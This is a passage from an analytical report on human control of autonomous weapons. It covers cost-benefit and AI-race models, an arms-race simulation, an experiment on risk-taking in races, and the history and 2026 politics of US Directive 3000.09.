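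The value of c is also different at sea. A missile that gets through may sink a ship with hundreds of people on board, so stopping it is worth much more than destroying a truck. Mistakenly shooting down a helicopter may do less harm than stopping the missile prevents, which would put c below 1. For an airliner, c would be much higher. When there is no attack, as in the case of the USS Vincennes, firing has no benefit to weigh against the mistake, so any delay for checking is worthwhile.

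### Whose mistakes count

So far, c has measured the full harm of a mistake, but the people choosing the weapon may bear only part of it. Suppose that a wrong hit does enough harm to cancel out five good hits, and that the drone unit bears a fifth of this harm, through wasted chances and trouble with its superiors. The unit then acts as if c were 1. If the link lasts on half of its flights, the unit values live control at 0.24 and autonomy at 0.30, so it chooses autonomy. When the full harm is counted (c = 5), live control is worth 0.20 and autonomy −0.10. The unit has chosen a weapon that does more harm than good, though it counts the choice as a gain in capability.

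*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes a similar problem among AI companies. In its model, each company gains from moving faster but bears only part of the catastrophe risk that its speed adds. When a drone hits the wrong vehicle, those who chose the weapon may bear an even smaller share of the harm. The companies in the model all lose their stake in a catastrophe, whereas a family in a village may suffer nearly all the harm from a drone's mistake and have no say in the choice of weapon.

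A force bears the full consequences of hitting its own soldiers, so even a commander indifferent to civilians has reason to keep people in control where friendly troops are nearby. The force bears only part of the consequences of killing civilians, but a government can increase that part by investigating the deaths and punishing negligence. This changes which weapon a unit prefers, even if the weapons themselves stay the same.

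### Models in which safety and performance share resources

Economists have modeled the choice between safety and performance mostly for companies or states racing to develop AI. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) applies such a model to states introducing a dangerous new military technology. A draft of the paper, *Information Hazards in AI Races*, calls the tradeoff "inherent" because each state has to divide its resources between safety and performance.

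Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, set out the division most explicitly. Each player buys computing power and spends an amount X_P on performance and X_S on safety. These produce

P = B · X_P^β

S = A · X_S^α · P^(−θ)

where P is performance and S is safety, expressed as the odds that the player causes no disaster. A and B measure how productive the spending is, and α and β how fast safety and performance grow with it. A player's chance of winning is its share of everyone's performance. In the main version, a disaster caused by any player cancels the prize and hurts them all.

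The parameter θ determines whether higher performance makes a system harder to make safe (positive θ) or easier (negative θ). Jensen and colleagues mention that customers are unlikely to buy self-driving cars unless the cars are both capable and safe.

Suppose two equal players each buy 100 units of computing power, with A and B at 1 and α and β at 0.5. If one player shifts from an even split to using 75 units for safety and 25 for performance, its chance of winning falls from 50% to 41%, whatever θ is. With θ = 1, its chance of causing no disaster rises from 50% to 63%. With θ = −1, that chance falls from 98.0% to 97.7%, because the lost performance had helped keep the system safe.

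For a given amount of computing power, more spending on safety always means less performance. A player can avoid the loss by buying more computing power, but safety never raises performance in this model because the formula for performance, P, doesn't include safety. The model assumes this, so it can't be evidence for it. Safety and performance still reinforce each other in the player's payoff, since a better chance of winning is worth more when a disaster is less likely to cancel the prize. They are therefore complements in Milgrom and Roberts's sense, even though the player has to trade one off against the other when computing power is fixed.

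Its main result about prices is that cheaper computing, which lets players buy more of everything, reduces safety among identical players if θ is greater than α/β. Doubling both kinds of spending multiplies S by 2^(α − θβ), so with the numbers above, safety grows if θ is below 1 and shrinks if θ is above 1. Jensen and colleagues checked their results by solving many cases on a computer and don't present them as proofs.

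This picture fits some of the burdens of controlling a weapon. Fibre-optic cable takes up payload that a drone could use for explosive, and each approval takes crew time that other approvals need. The picture doesn't fit cases where control improves performance directly, such as when a pilot rejects a decoy. To include these cases, a model of weapons would have to make P depend on control, and more control could then raise the chance of winning.

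Jensen and colleagues also distinguish investment from choices about how to use a finished system, such as whether to let a car drive itself only on highways or also in cities. They expect that with these choices, more performance makes safety harder to achieve. Switching a drone to autonomous search is such a choice, because the drone reaches more targets but also encounters more things it could mistake for a target.

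*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) blurs the distinction. It reports that people often view investments in safety and capability as "substitutes" because safety work takes time and computing power. That describes a cost but leaves open whether more capability makes safety work less valuable. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) is more careful. It concludes that rivals will cut work on keeping AI aligned with human aims to the minimum if that work slows the growth of capability. This is a condition on a first derivative like ∂C/∂h. If control raised capability instead, this argument would give no reason to cut it.

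*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer who pays for safety, for performance, and for a cross-term that depends on both. The cross-term can be negative or positive, so safety can make performance cheaper or more expensive. If one unit of either costs 1 by itself, one unit of each costs 1 in total when the cross-term's coefficient is −0.5, and 3 when it is +0.5. In runs with a negative cross-term and a legal minimum for safety on the developer of the underlying AI, that developer exceeded the minimum.

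Their developers, though, earn money from safety as well as performance. A military unit has an equivalent incentive only if it bears the consequences of its own mistakes. If it does, and its pilots use the same video both to spare civilians and to find real targets, the unit would have reason to keep the pilots in control even where no rule requires it.

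## Does rivalry force states to give up control they would rather keep?

A commander choosing between a pilot and an autonomous drone can weigh successful strikes against mistakes. A government also has to consider what its rivals will do, and it may fear losing to a state that cares less about human control.

Suppose one state automates part of its targeting so that it can act faster. Its rival is now slower and less secure, so it automates too. Having lost its lead, the first state automates further, and the rival follows. In the end neither is ahead, and both have less control over their weapons than they wanted.

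Political scientists call this kind of trap a *security dilemma*, in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) gives an example from the First World War. Germany developed chemical weapons partly because it feared French work on poison gas. Soldiers on both sides then suffered gas attacks, which gave neither side much of an advantage.

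Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, raised the problem in 2016. He imagined that America's competitors "go to Terminators" while American machines still only help people, and that the Terminators make decisions faster, "even if they're bad". He asked how the United States would respond.

Some Chinese scholars have written about a battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat becomes too fast for humans to make decisions. American writers call a similar scenario "hyperwar". Scharre worries that political leaders would then be unable to contain or end a war, because their own forces would be acting faster than the leaders could make decisions.

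### A race in spending or in speed?

Scharre denies that any of this is an arms race in the usual sense. He uses a 1979 definition by Michael Wallace, which requires comparable rivals to raise military spending abnormally fast because of each other. Military spending normally grows 4 to 5% a year after inflation, and in an arms race it grows more than 10%. AI research made up about $5 billion, or 0.7%, of the Pentagon's 2020 budget. Scharre sees the danger in a competition over speed, which he compares to predators and prey evolving in response to each other.

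His case about spending has weakened. In April 2026, the Pentagon asked Congress for $1.5 trillion, 42% more than the current year's budget, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The request included $54.6 billion for an office that develops autonomous systems, up from $225.9 million. But Task & Purpose reports that the new figure combines the department's spending on all unmanned systems, including training and maintenance, so it isn't all new money or all for autonomy. DefenseScoop (2026) adds that $350 billion of the $1.5 trillion depends on a separate legislative procedure. Without that money, the budget would grow by about 9% before inflation, just under Wallace's threshold. His definition also requires that a rival's spending grow just as abnormally, and that the growth come from the rivalry rather than domestic politics.

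### When a rival's automation changes the best choice

Whether a state should follow a rival that automates depends on three quantities. Let g be what a state gains by being faster than its rival, l what it loses by being slower, and r the harm it expects from having less control over its own weapons. If both states keep control, each scores 0. If only one automates, it scores g − r and its rival scores −l. If both automate, neither is faster and each scores −r.

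The table uses invented numbers, with l (4) larger than g (2) because falling behind in a war may hurt a state more than getting ahead would help it.

| Harm from lost control (r) | Best choice if the rival keeps control | Best choice if the rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Automate (1 against 0) | Automate (−1 against −4) |
| 3 | Keep control (0 against −1) | Automate (−3 against −4) |
| 5 | Keep control (0 against −3) | Keep control (−4 against −5) |

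When r is 1, each state automates whatever the other does, and both end up with −1 when they could have had 0. Promises don't help much, because each state would gain by breaking its own. When r is 3, a state automates only if it expects its rival to, so credible reassurance could keep people in control on both sides. When r is 5, a rival's automation doesn't force a state to automate.

Work's question is about the last column, and he asks it of machine decisions "even if they're bad." Bad decisions raise r for any state that copies them, but they also lower l, because a rival that wastes its missiles on decoys is less dangerous. If r is 3 and l falls from 4 to 2.5, the state does better to keep control and accept being slower.

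Armed forces have their own reasons to think r is large. In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), Scharre writes that after Patriot batteries shot down a second friendly aircraft in 2003, the US military effectively took Patriot offline for the rest of the invasion of Iraq. The military no longer trusted the system and so lost all use of it, which is a much bigger loss than a few seconds per shot.

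If human control adds to capability, the dilemma disappears, because the state that automates becomes weaker. Scharre makes a similar point about nuclear weapons in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in October 2025. He argues that if the United States thinks automating a nuclear launch is unwise, another country's decision to do it is no reason to follow.

### Does deciding faster win?

INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, argues that operations across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace already move faster than people can handle unaided, and that the advantage is shifting to forces that can act at "computational speed".

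JAPCC's *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI* partly disagrees, saying that quicker decisions aren't necessarily better and that acting at the right moment can matter more than acting first. The OODA loop ("observe, orient, decide, act") is an American model of combat in which the side that completes the cycle faster gains the advantage.

Missile supply also limits what fast decisions can achieve. Suppose one force's officers approve 12 targets an hour and are right 90% of the time, while another force's software picks 60 an hour and is right 60% of the time. Suppose also that every missile hits what it is aimed at.

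| Missiles available per hour | Right targets hit, officers deciding | Right targets hit, software deciding |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10.8 | 36 |
| 18 | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 7.2 |
| 6 | 5.4 | 3.6 |

With 60 missiles an hour, the software's speed more than makes up for its mistakes. Below 18 an hour, the officers do better, because the force runs out of missiles before it runs out of targets. Speed therefore matters most in the opening hours of a war, when both sides have full stockpiles, and less once they can fire missiles only as fast as factories make them. An Army War College article on military AI adoption lists mass production of munitions and faster fielding and adaptation among the ways rivals could erode American superiority.

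Cheap drones move a force back toward the top row. Ukraine's 200,000 drones a month come to about 280 an hour. At that volume, a force runs short of pilots, which is a reason to automate whether or not a rival is faster.

Even where speed matters, removing the person may save little time. Scharre says the US Army wants to cut the time between getting a satellite image and giving the artillery a usable target from hours to minutes. Suppose this now takes two hours, including five minutes for an officer's check. If software cuts the rest to five minutes, the whole process takes ten minutes with the officer still deciding, and removing the officer would save only five more. Those five minutes would matter against a missile launcher that drives away after eight minutes, but not against a bridge or a fuel depot.

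### Speed that physics imposes and speed that people choose

A ship's crew can't change the flight time of a missile that has just come over the horizon, but the pace of most warfare is less fixed. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that AI won't change how long missiles and aircraft take to cover a distance. He expects that even in a highly automated war, an exchange of missile salvos would last several hours and a ground invasion at least several days.

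He makes an exception for cyberspace. Attacks there can spread in seconds because nothing has to fly to a target, so people may have to hand control to machines much sooner.

An attacker's choice of speed puts a physical limit on how long the defender has to respond. A country that fires hundreds of missiles at airfields in one salvo hopes to destroy aircraft before they can take off. The defender can automate its response, but it can also spread its aircraft over more airfields or put them in hardened shelters. If enough aircraft will survive the first salvo, the defender's commanders can take longer to decide what to do next.

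The same choice exists with nuclear weapons. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had only minutes to decide what to report. He knew the system was new, he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radars had detected nothing. He correctly reported a malfunction. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. The pressure on Petrov came partly from the missiles' flight time and partly from the fear that a first strike would destroy Soviet missiles in their silos. A state that trusts its submarines to survive such a strike has less reason to launch before it is sure it is under attack.

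An attacking force has even more choice about how fast to act. When US forces struck 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours, some of those targets may have been launchers about to fire. But a factory would still have been there the next day, so if US forces rushed the checks on one, they chose to.

### Does the other side have to answer in kind?

Scharre expects drone swarms to force defenders to use more autonomy, because the threat will change too quickly for people to follow. This is plausible for a swarm of thousands, but the war in Ukraine hasn't gone that way so far. Russia now programs some attack drones to navigate without a link, yet Ukraine still stops most raids with guns, missiles and interceptors, many of which people steer or aim. Autonomy alone doesn't make a drone fly faster, so it doesn't give the defender less time to respond.

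The war in Ukraine supports the idea that a technical lead seldom lasts, since Ukrainians copied Russia's fibre-optic drone within about a week. But in that case, competition made both armies adopt a weapon that preserved human control.

Rivalry could also tempt states to field AI weapons before they have tested them properly, which Scharre calls a "race to the bottom" on safety. His most detailed example of skipped tests is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft with tilting rotors. The program ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition that later caused a crash, killing 19 people. The program manager blamed a funding deadline, though, so the case shows that armed forces can skip tests even when they aren't racing a rival.

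In the October 2025 interview, Scharre thought that something like hyperwar might be 30 or 40 years away, mainly because armed forces are slow to change how they fight. Rodriguez, his interviewer, summarizes his view of the United States and China as an "adoption competition". Scharre also thought isolated autonomous weapons would likely appear on the battlefield within five to ten years. Nine months later, Russia's antenna-less Molniya drone killed three people in Zaporizhzhia. If it chose its own target, such weapons arrived at the very start of the period he gave, or before it if the V2U was already choosing its own targets in 2025. Single autonomous weapons can evidently spread faster than the large networks of them that hyperwar would require.

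### Flash crashes and circuit breakers

On May 6, 2010, automated trading helped wipe roughly a trillion dollars off American share prices within minutes. Scharre compared this "flash crash" to a possible "flash war" in Foreign Policy (2018). Two automated forces could react to each other so quickly that a small incident becomes a battle before anyone in charge knows about it.

Financial regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices move too fast. States have no regulator above them that could halt a war, and Scharre writes that there is no good way to pause one.

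The comparison exaggerates the danger in some ways. A trading program can send thousands of orders in a second at almost no cost, whereas a military force has a limited number of missiles, and they take minutes to arrive. Those minutes give leaders some chance to stop a second round. But the comparison also understates the danger, because most share prices recovered the same day and the exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades, while nobody can undo a missile strike.

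A state can still build circuit breakers into its own weapons without waiting for a treaty. White (2026), deputy director of a strategy center at the US Army War College, proposes two forms of prior control. Automated systems would default to restraint when uncertain, for example by going into standby, and commanders would set the confidence score a system needs before it acts. Commanders would demand near-certainty during a tense crisis and accept less when missiles are already arriving.

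If a defensive weapon goes into standby whenever its sensors pick up something strange, an enemy could take advantage by showing it something strange just before attacking. Standby is a safer default for a weapon that might start a war than for a gun protecting a ship already under fire.

White thinks the shift to machines that act on their own predictions is already under way, and he cites Ukrainian drones with terminal guidance as one example. In most of those drones, though, a pilot chooses the target before the guidance takes over. His other examples, such as Phalanx and Iron Dome, fit his description better, but armed forces have had automatic air defences for decades without automating the rest of war.

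### A simulated race between two states

In *Understanding Arms Races for Autonomous Military Capabilities*, Wilmes and van Waas (2024), of the Dutch research organization TNO, simulate an arms race between a leading state with a large economy and a rising state whose economy is smaller but growing faster. Each state estimates how many autonomous systems the other has, decides how far ahead it wants to be, and buys more. The researchers ran the model 5,000 times, each time simulating 30 years with different values for inputs such as economic growth, delays in buying weapons and errors in judging the rival.

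A run counts as an arms race if either state's defense spending grows by more than 50% within five years. The winner is the state with the larger fleet at the end, measured as the number of systems multiplied by their average effectiveness. Two policies were also tested. In one, both states agree that a machine may act only after a person has approved its suggestion. In the other, the leading state obstructs its rival's access to money, parts and scientists. The last column of the table combines the results for runs with and without a race.

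| Policy | Runs with a race | Leader's wins in races | Leader's wins without a race | Leader's wins in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 26% | 50% | 40% |
| Cap on autonomy | 29% | 12% | 49% | 38% |
| Leader obstructs rival | 10% | 87% | 85% | 85% |

The abstract says that most runs lead to arms races, which the 40% contradicts.

With the cap, the leader's chance of winning across all runs falls only from 40% to 38%. Its share of wins in races falls much more, from 26% to 12%, but there are also fewer races, and the leader does much better without one. *Modelling a Race for Autonomy* (Wilmes, 2023), the master's thesis behind the model, used 1,000 runs for each policy. If the later paper used the same number, chance could explain the two-point difference in the overall result.

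Wilmes and van Waas warn that a leading state that insists on more human control risks losing. That result comes mostly from their own assumptions. They represent the leader's higher ethical standards as a need for more operators and longer training. In the thesis, the leader needs an estimated 0.5 to 10 operators per system and the rival an estimated 0.01 to 2. At the midpoints of these ranges, the leader needs about five times as many operators. It also pays each of them nearly three times as much, which is unrelated to human control.

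The scoring puts human control at a further disadvantage by counting more autonomy as greater effectiveness. A fleet gets no credit for sparing friendly troops or rejecting decoys, and the two states never fight. The simulation can therefore show what follows if control is expensive and brings no military benefit, but not whether either assumption is true.

Even the 40% figure includes many races with defense spending that Wilmes treats as unrealistic. According to the thesis, at least one state spends more than 46% of its economic output on defense in about two-thirds of the races. Without those runs, races occur in only about one run in six.

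The simulation also models a spending race, the kind Scharre says isn't happening. It has no battles in which one side could decide faster than the other. But it adds to his argument the finding that races are more common when both states react quickly to each other's purchases. Slower reactions, or a third party who calms the two sides down, could make a race less likely.

### A race in which safety costs speed

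Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, published a much simpler model that later work on AI races often builds on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is

c − s

and the highest score wins. The winner then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the others, where e measures how much the teams dislike losing to each other. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

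Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, which it does with probability 1/n when there are n teams. The expected loss is therefore ε/n. A team has no reason to change its safety when the two are equal, which gives

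s = μ/(en)

or full safety if that number is above 1.

When μ (the importance of capability relative to cutting corners) and e (how much teams dislike losing to each other) are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. Halving e leads the two teams to choose full safety. Doubling μ has the same effect, because capability then matters more than cutting corners. The chance of disaster is higher when teams know everyone's capabilities. For two teams with μ and e at 1, it rises from 50% to 67%.

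This model fits a weapon only where human control slows it down. It assumes that safety lowers a team's score (c − s), just as the TNO simulation assumed a penalty for using operators. That assumption roughly holds for a crew that must approve every shot at a salvo, but not for a pilot who rejects decoys. If safety raised the score, every team in the model would choose full safety, however much it disliked the others.

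The disaster also has to harm everyone. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) point out in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that the model gives every team a payoff of zero after a disaster. An accidental nuclear war might come close to that, but a drone hitting the wrong truck doesn't, so the state that launched it has less reason to be careful than a team in the model.

The result about information is the hardest to apply to real governments. The model's uninformed teams still know the true range of capabilities, so they don't imagine a rival stronger than any that could exist, but real governments might. In the TNO simulation, a larger error in judging the rival's fleet makes a state more eager to build, so better information could calm a race between states that overestimate each other.

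### Do people take more risks when they fall behind?

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They analyzed the choices of 338 people recruited online, who played in pairs as rival technology companies. In each round, a player chose Safe and moved one step, or chose Unsafe and moved 1.5 steps with a higher immediate payoff. The race ended at random after at least five rounds, and the player who was ahead won a prize of 100. The winner could then lose all their earnings to a setback, and each Unsafe choice they had made raised that risk. For a winner who had always chosen Unsafe, the risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

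Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would help predict their choices. The results supported neither prediction. The researchers then looked for other patterns, but patterns found this way are weaker evidence because anyone who checks for enough of them will find some by chance.

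The clearest pattern was that players copied their rivals. In the fullest analyses, a player who was level in the race and had just chosen Safe had 80 to 90% higher odds of choosing Unsafe next if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. This resembles the security dilemma, although it doesn't prove that the rival's move caused the response.

The effect in the title is weaker. When both players in a pair had just chosen Safe, a player who was further behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe. The p-value was 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold, when the analysis accounted for players' first-round choices, and 0.113 when it didn't. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction.

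The rules of the game also made small leads very valuable. Against a rival who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe round was enough to win the whole prize. In a nine-round race, choosing Unsafe once carried only a 10% risk of a setback, even in the riskiest version. Few advantages in war are so decisive, except perhaps a successful first strike. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so we can't learn from the experiment how people act when their mistakes would hurt strangers.

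Players could also see exactly what their rival had just done. A government usually can't, because two drones with the same camera and computer may differ only in their software. Ukraine learned what the Molniya's code was written to detect by recovering the computers from wrecks. Without such evidence, a state responds to what it believes its rival has built, and it may give up control to match a weapon that doesn't exist.

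## Have governments changed their rules because of jamming and speed?

American policy has covered lost communications links and massed attacks since 2012, long before the war in Ukraine made drone jamming routine. The United States is now rewriting that policy and setting up a command for autonomous warfare. Officials have mostly attributed these changes to slow procurement, cost and the rapid progress of AI. They have said little in public about jamming or attacks that leave too little time for decisions.

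### When the link fails

The policy is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012 and had its last major revision in 2023. In the 2012 version, the Department of Defense required designers to ensure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform would not respond to "degraded or lost communications" by selecting and attacking a target that no authorized person had already selected. A drone cut off by jamming could finish attacking a truck its pilot had already marked, but it could not choose and attack one on its own.

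The current version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), leaves that rule out. This probably changes little for a drone designed to hunt by itself when jammed. Under the 2012 rule, the department could already allow such a weapon if three senior officials approved it before development and again before fielding. The 2023 version still requires a similar review. It exempts a semi-autonomous weapon only if nobody intends it to work as an autonomous weapon in any of its modes, and a drone that hunts by itself after losing its link has such a mode.

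Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, reads the new wording as a clarification that any weapon with an autonomous mode needs review (Scharre 2023, in *Noteworthy*). He doesn't comment on the missing rule, but he covers only the changes he considers most significant.

The word "intended" leaves a gap. Suppose the link has failed, and the tracker loses a marked truck behind some trees and locks onto the next vehicle it detects. Nobody meant the drone to choose that vehicle, so it does not count as having an autonomous mode and needs no senior review. The 2012 rule covered this case directly. The 2023 version gives designers only a general duty to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", and the department relies on testing to catch the problem.

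Another change made the rule slightly stricter. In 2012, a weapon that couldn't keep an attack within the commander's limits had to end it or "seek" the operator's input, and the 2023 version replaced "seek" with "obtain". A jammed drone can seek input without getting any, so the new verb makes it clearer that the drone must end the attack. The 2023 version also adds limits on area to the older limits on time, which Scharre takes to mean that the department can't field autonomous weapons without limits on both.

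### Exemptions for fast and massed attacks

The department has taken the speed of attacks into account since the 2012 version, which let supervised autonomous weapons defend crewed bases and ships against "time-critical or saturation attacks" without the senior review, as long as they didn't target people. The 2023 version widens this exemption.

| Situation | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
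| Fast or massed attack on a crewed base or ship | No senior review for a supervised weapon at the base or on the ship | No senior review, even if the weapon is elsewhere on a network |
| Attack on an uncrewed vehicle or vessel | Senior review | No senior review for a supervised weapon, even if the attack is neither fast nor massed |
| Urgent military need | The reviewing officials together may ask for a waiver | Any one of them may ask |

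Scharre points out that the old exemption kept people next to the weapon, where they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The new exemption lets the department put a supervised system such as Aegis on an uncrewed ship without special approval. The supervisor would then depend on a connection that an enemy can jam. If the connection fails while the system is in automatic mode, the system may keep firing, and the operator couldn't stop it.

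The directive partly addresses this by requiring that operators of a supervised weapon be able to intervene even when the weapon fails. The Department of Defense counts jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. Read strictly, the requirement means that a remote gun needs a second connection or a way to stop itself when the first connection fails. The directive doesn't state this explicitly, and a gun that stops whenever someone jams its network would be easy to defeat.

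The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles also drops the condition that the attack be fast or massed, so speed can't be the whole reason for it. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), the department's own news article, attributes the revision to advances in technology and changes in the department's structure and in the security environment. Changes in the security environment could include jamming and salvos, but the phrase is broad enough to cover almost anything. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the revision, called it "not a major policy change" and emphasized its clearer language, according to Breaking Defense (2023).

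### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

Both versions require weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They also require the department to train operators to understand what the weapon can and can't do. The controls must show operators the weapon's status and let them switch its functions on and off. Whoever authorizes or operates the weapon must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

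None of this requires a person to approve each target or to keep a working link until impact. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 government paper that describes "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of one weapon. A ship's crew that switches on an automatic gun can meet the standard, and so can a pilot who marks every truck. This flexibility is probably the main reason jamming and speed haven't forced the United States to change the rule, which already allows less live control when there is less time or no link.

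Officials sometimes describe the rule as much stricter than it is. In February 2021, Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that department policy required a human "within the decision cycle at some point to authorize the engagement". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* says he is "simply wrong". This mistake may lead people who defend against drone swarms to ask for a policy change they don't need.

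The same confusion was still around in 2026. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes an unnamed defense official as saying that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive doesn't require a human in the loop, though that may be American practice.

### The 2026 order to rewrite the directive

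President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on June 5. It gave the Secretary of Defense 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that, because AI systems are improving quickly.

The memorandum also blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and dependence on single suppliers, and accuses competitors of using autonomous technologies with little regard for human oversight. It doesn't mention lost links or the time available to decide whether to fire. The provision closest to jamming requires that no company or adversary be able to disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, but it seems to be aimed mostly at suppliers. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had clashed with the AI company Anthropic, which refused contract changes that removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and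 domestic mass surveillance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

The revised directive must be consistent with the memorandum, which requires AI systems to be "controllable". The White House defines this as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A drone without an antenna can't be monitored during flight, so the department could hardly field such drones if the requirement applied to every flight. The requirement would be much easier to meet if retraining the software between missions counted as corrective action. The new directive will need to settle which reading applies.

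Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, objected to the pace in a June 12 letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, warning that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths (Gallego 2026). He added that an ally might respond to such an incident by restricting American bases or overflights, and that an enemy could exploit this by tricking a hastily fielded weapon into causing one. In effect, he was arguing that control adds to military capability, since losing a base could harm the United States far more than missing a few targets. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this risk and requested answers by June 26. He had received none when he spoke to NOTUS, before that deadline.

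Horowitz, who has since left the Pentagon, is less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to put reliability first, though he would like Congress to write the human role into law.

The 90 days ended on September 3. By early December there was no public report of a revised directive, so the 2023 version is apparently still in force. The department could have finished the revision without publishing it. By law, though, it must notify the defense committees of any change within 30 days and explain its reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service. That explanation, if it becomes public, should be the best evidence of whether jamming or speed influenced the change.

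One account of American policy cites speed as a reason to change the rules, but the source is weak. *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, relays a report by unnamed Western media about a revised Pentagon doctrine on choosing targets. Under current rules, people initiate the action. The new doctrine reportedly allows a later move to systems in which AI initiates it under human control, and suggests that the speed of future war and rivals' success with AI may require fully autonomous systems. If the account is accurate, American planners see speed as a reason to give up some control in the future. A spokesperson for the Joint Chiefs of Staff attributed the revision to years of study and lessons learned.

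### What Congress might require

In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defense bill with its own rules for autonomous weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, operators would have to be able to supervise these weapons and intervene or end an attack. The weapons would need fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and would have to send monitoring data and record how they selected targets. The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

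These rules would be much harder to meet with a drone that has lost its link than with a ship's gun, which its crew can turn off. After launch, nobody can manually control a drone that has no antenna or receive data from it. A timer that ends the mission might count as a way to end an attack, but it wouldn't let anyone supervise the drone. If the final law required supervision throughout the flight, it would be stricter than the 2012 rule on lost communications, which let a drone finish an attack that a person had chosen.

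The bill also draws on a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly to write the existing directive into law. An article in Small Wars Journal suggests that his amendment would effectively override the president's order by keeping people in the kill chain. That would be an overstatement if the amendment only codified the directive, which doesn't require a person to approve each attack. But the amendment would make the senior review much harder to remove.

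Jamming and speed don't seem to have prompted these provisions either. Kelly introduced his bill, the U.S. Senate's *To establish requirements for human judgment in the use of force* (2026), on June 4, a day before the president signed the memorandum, so the bill wasn't a response to it. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) links the Senate rules to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The full Senate hadn't taken up the bill in June, and the House's own version calls for updates to policy on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*.

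### A command for autonomous warfare

On September 30, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command that would speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. He presented it as a response to advances in drone warfare and AI-enabled targeting (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). He said Ukraine showed the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt", and he promised to bring procurement and operations together.

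Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on December 2 that the Pentagon plans to choose a commander by January 7 and have the command working by October 1, 2027, a timetable set in a one-page memo of November 30. If Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation in time, the defense secretary is expected to delegate authority he already has, according to the memo. The memo describes the mission as building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying more value than one spends. In the published accounts, nothing in the command's mission or timetable changes who may select a target.

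Hegseth's October counter-drone directive does cite speed, but the speed of bureaucracy rather than of combat. A spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force promised not to accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*). The corrected version issued in November targets the long approval process for buying and fielding weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Faster purchasing might give a crew better sensors and more time, but it doesn't change who decides to fire.

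American officials know that lost communication links make autonomy attractive. The Congressional Research Service says the expected military use of autonomous weapons is in operations where communications are degraded or blocked. But armed forces can buy such weapons for that purpose under existing rules.

### Ukraine, Russia and China

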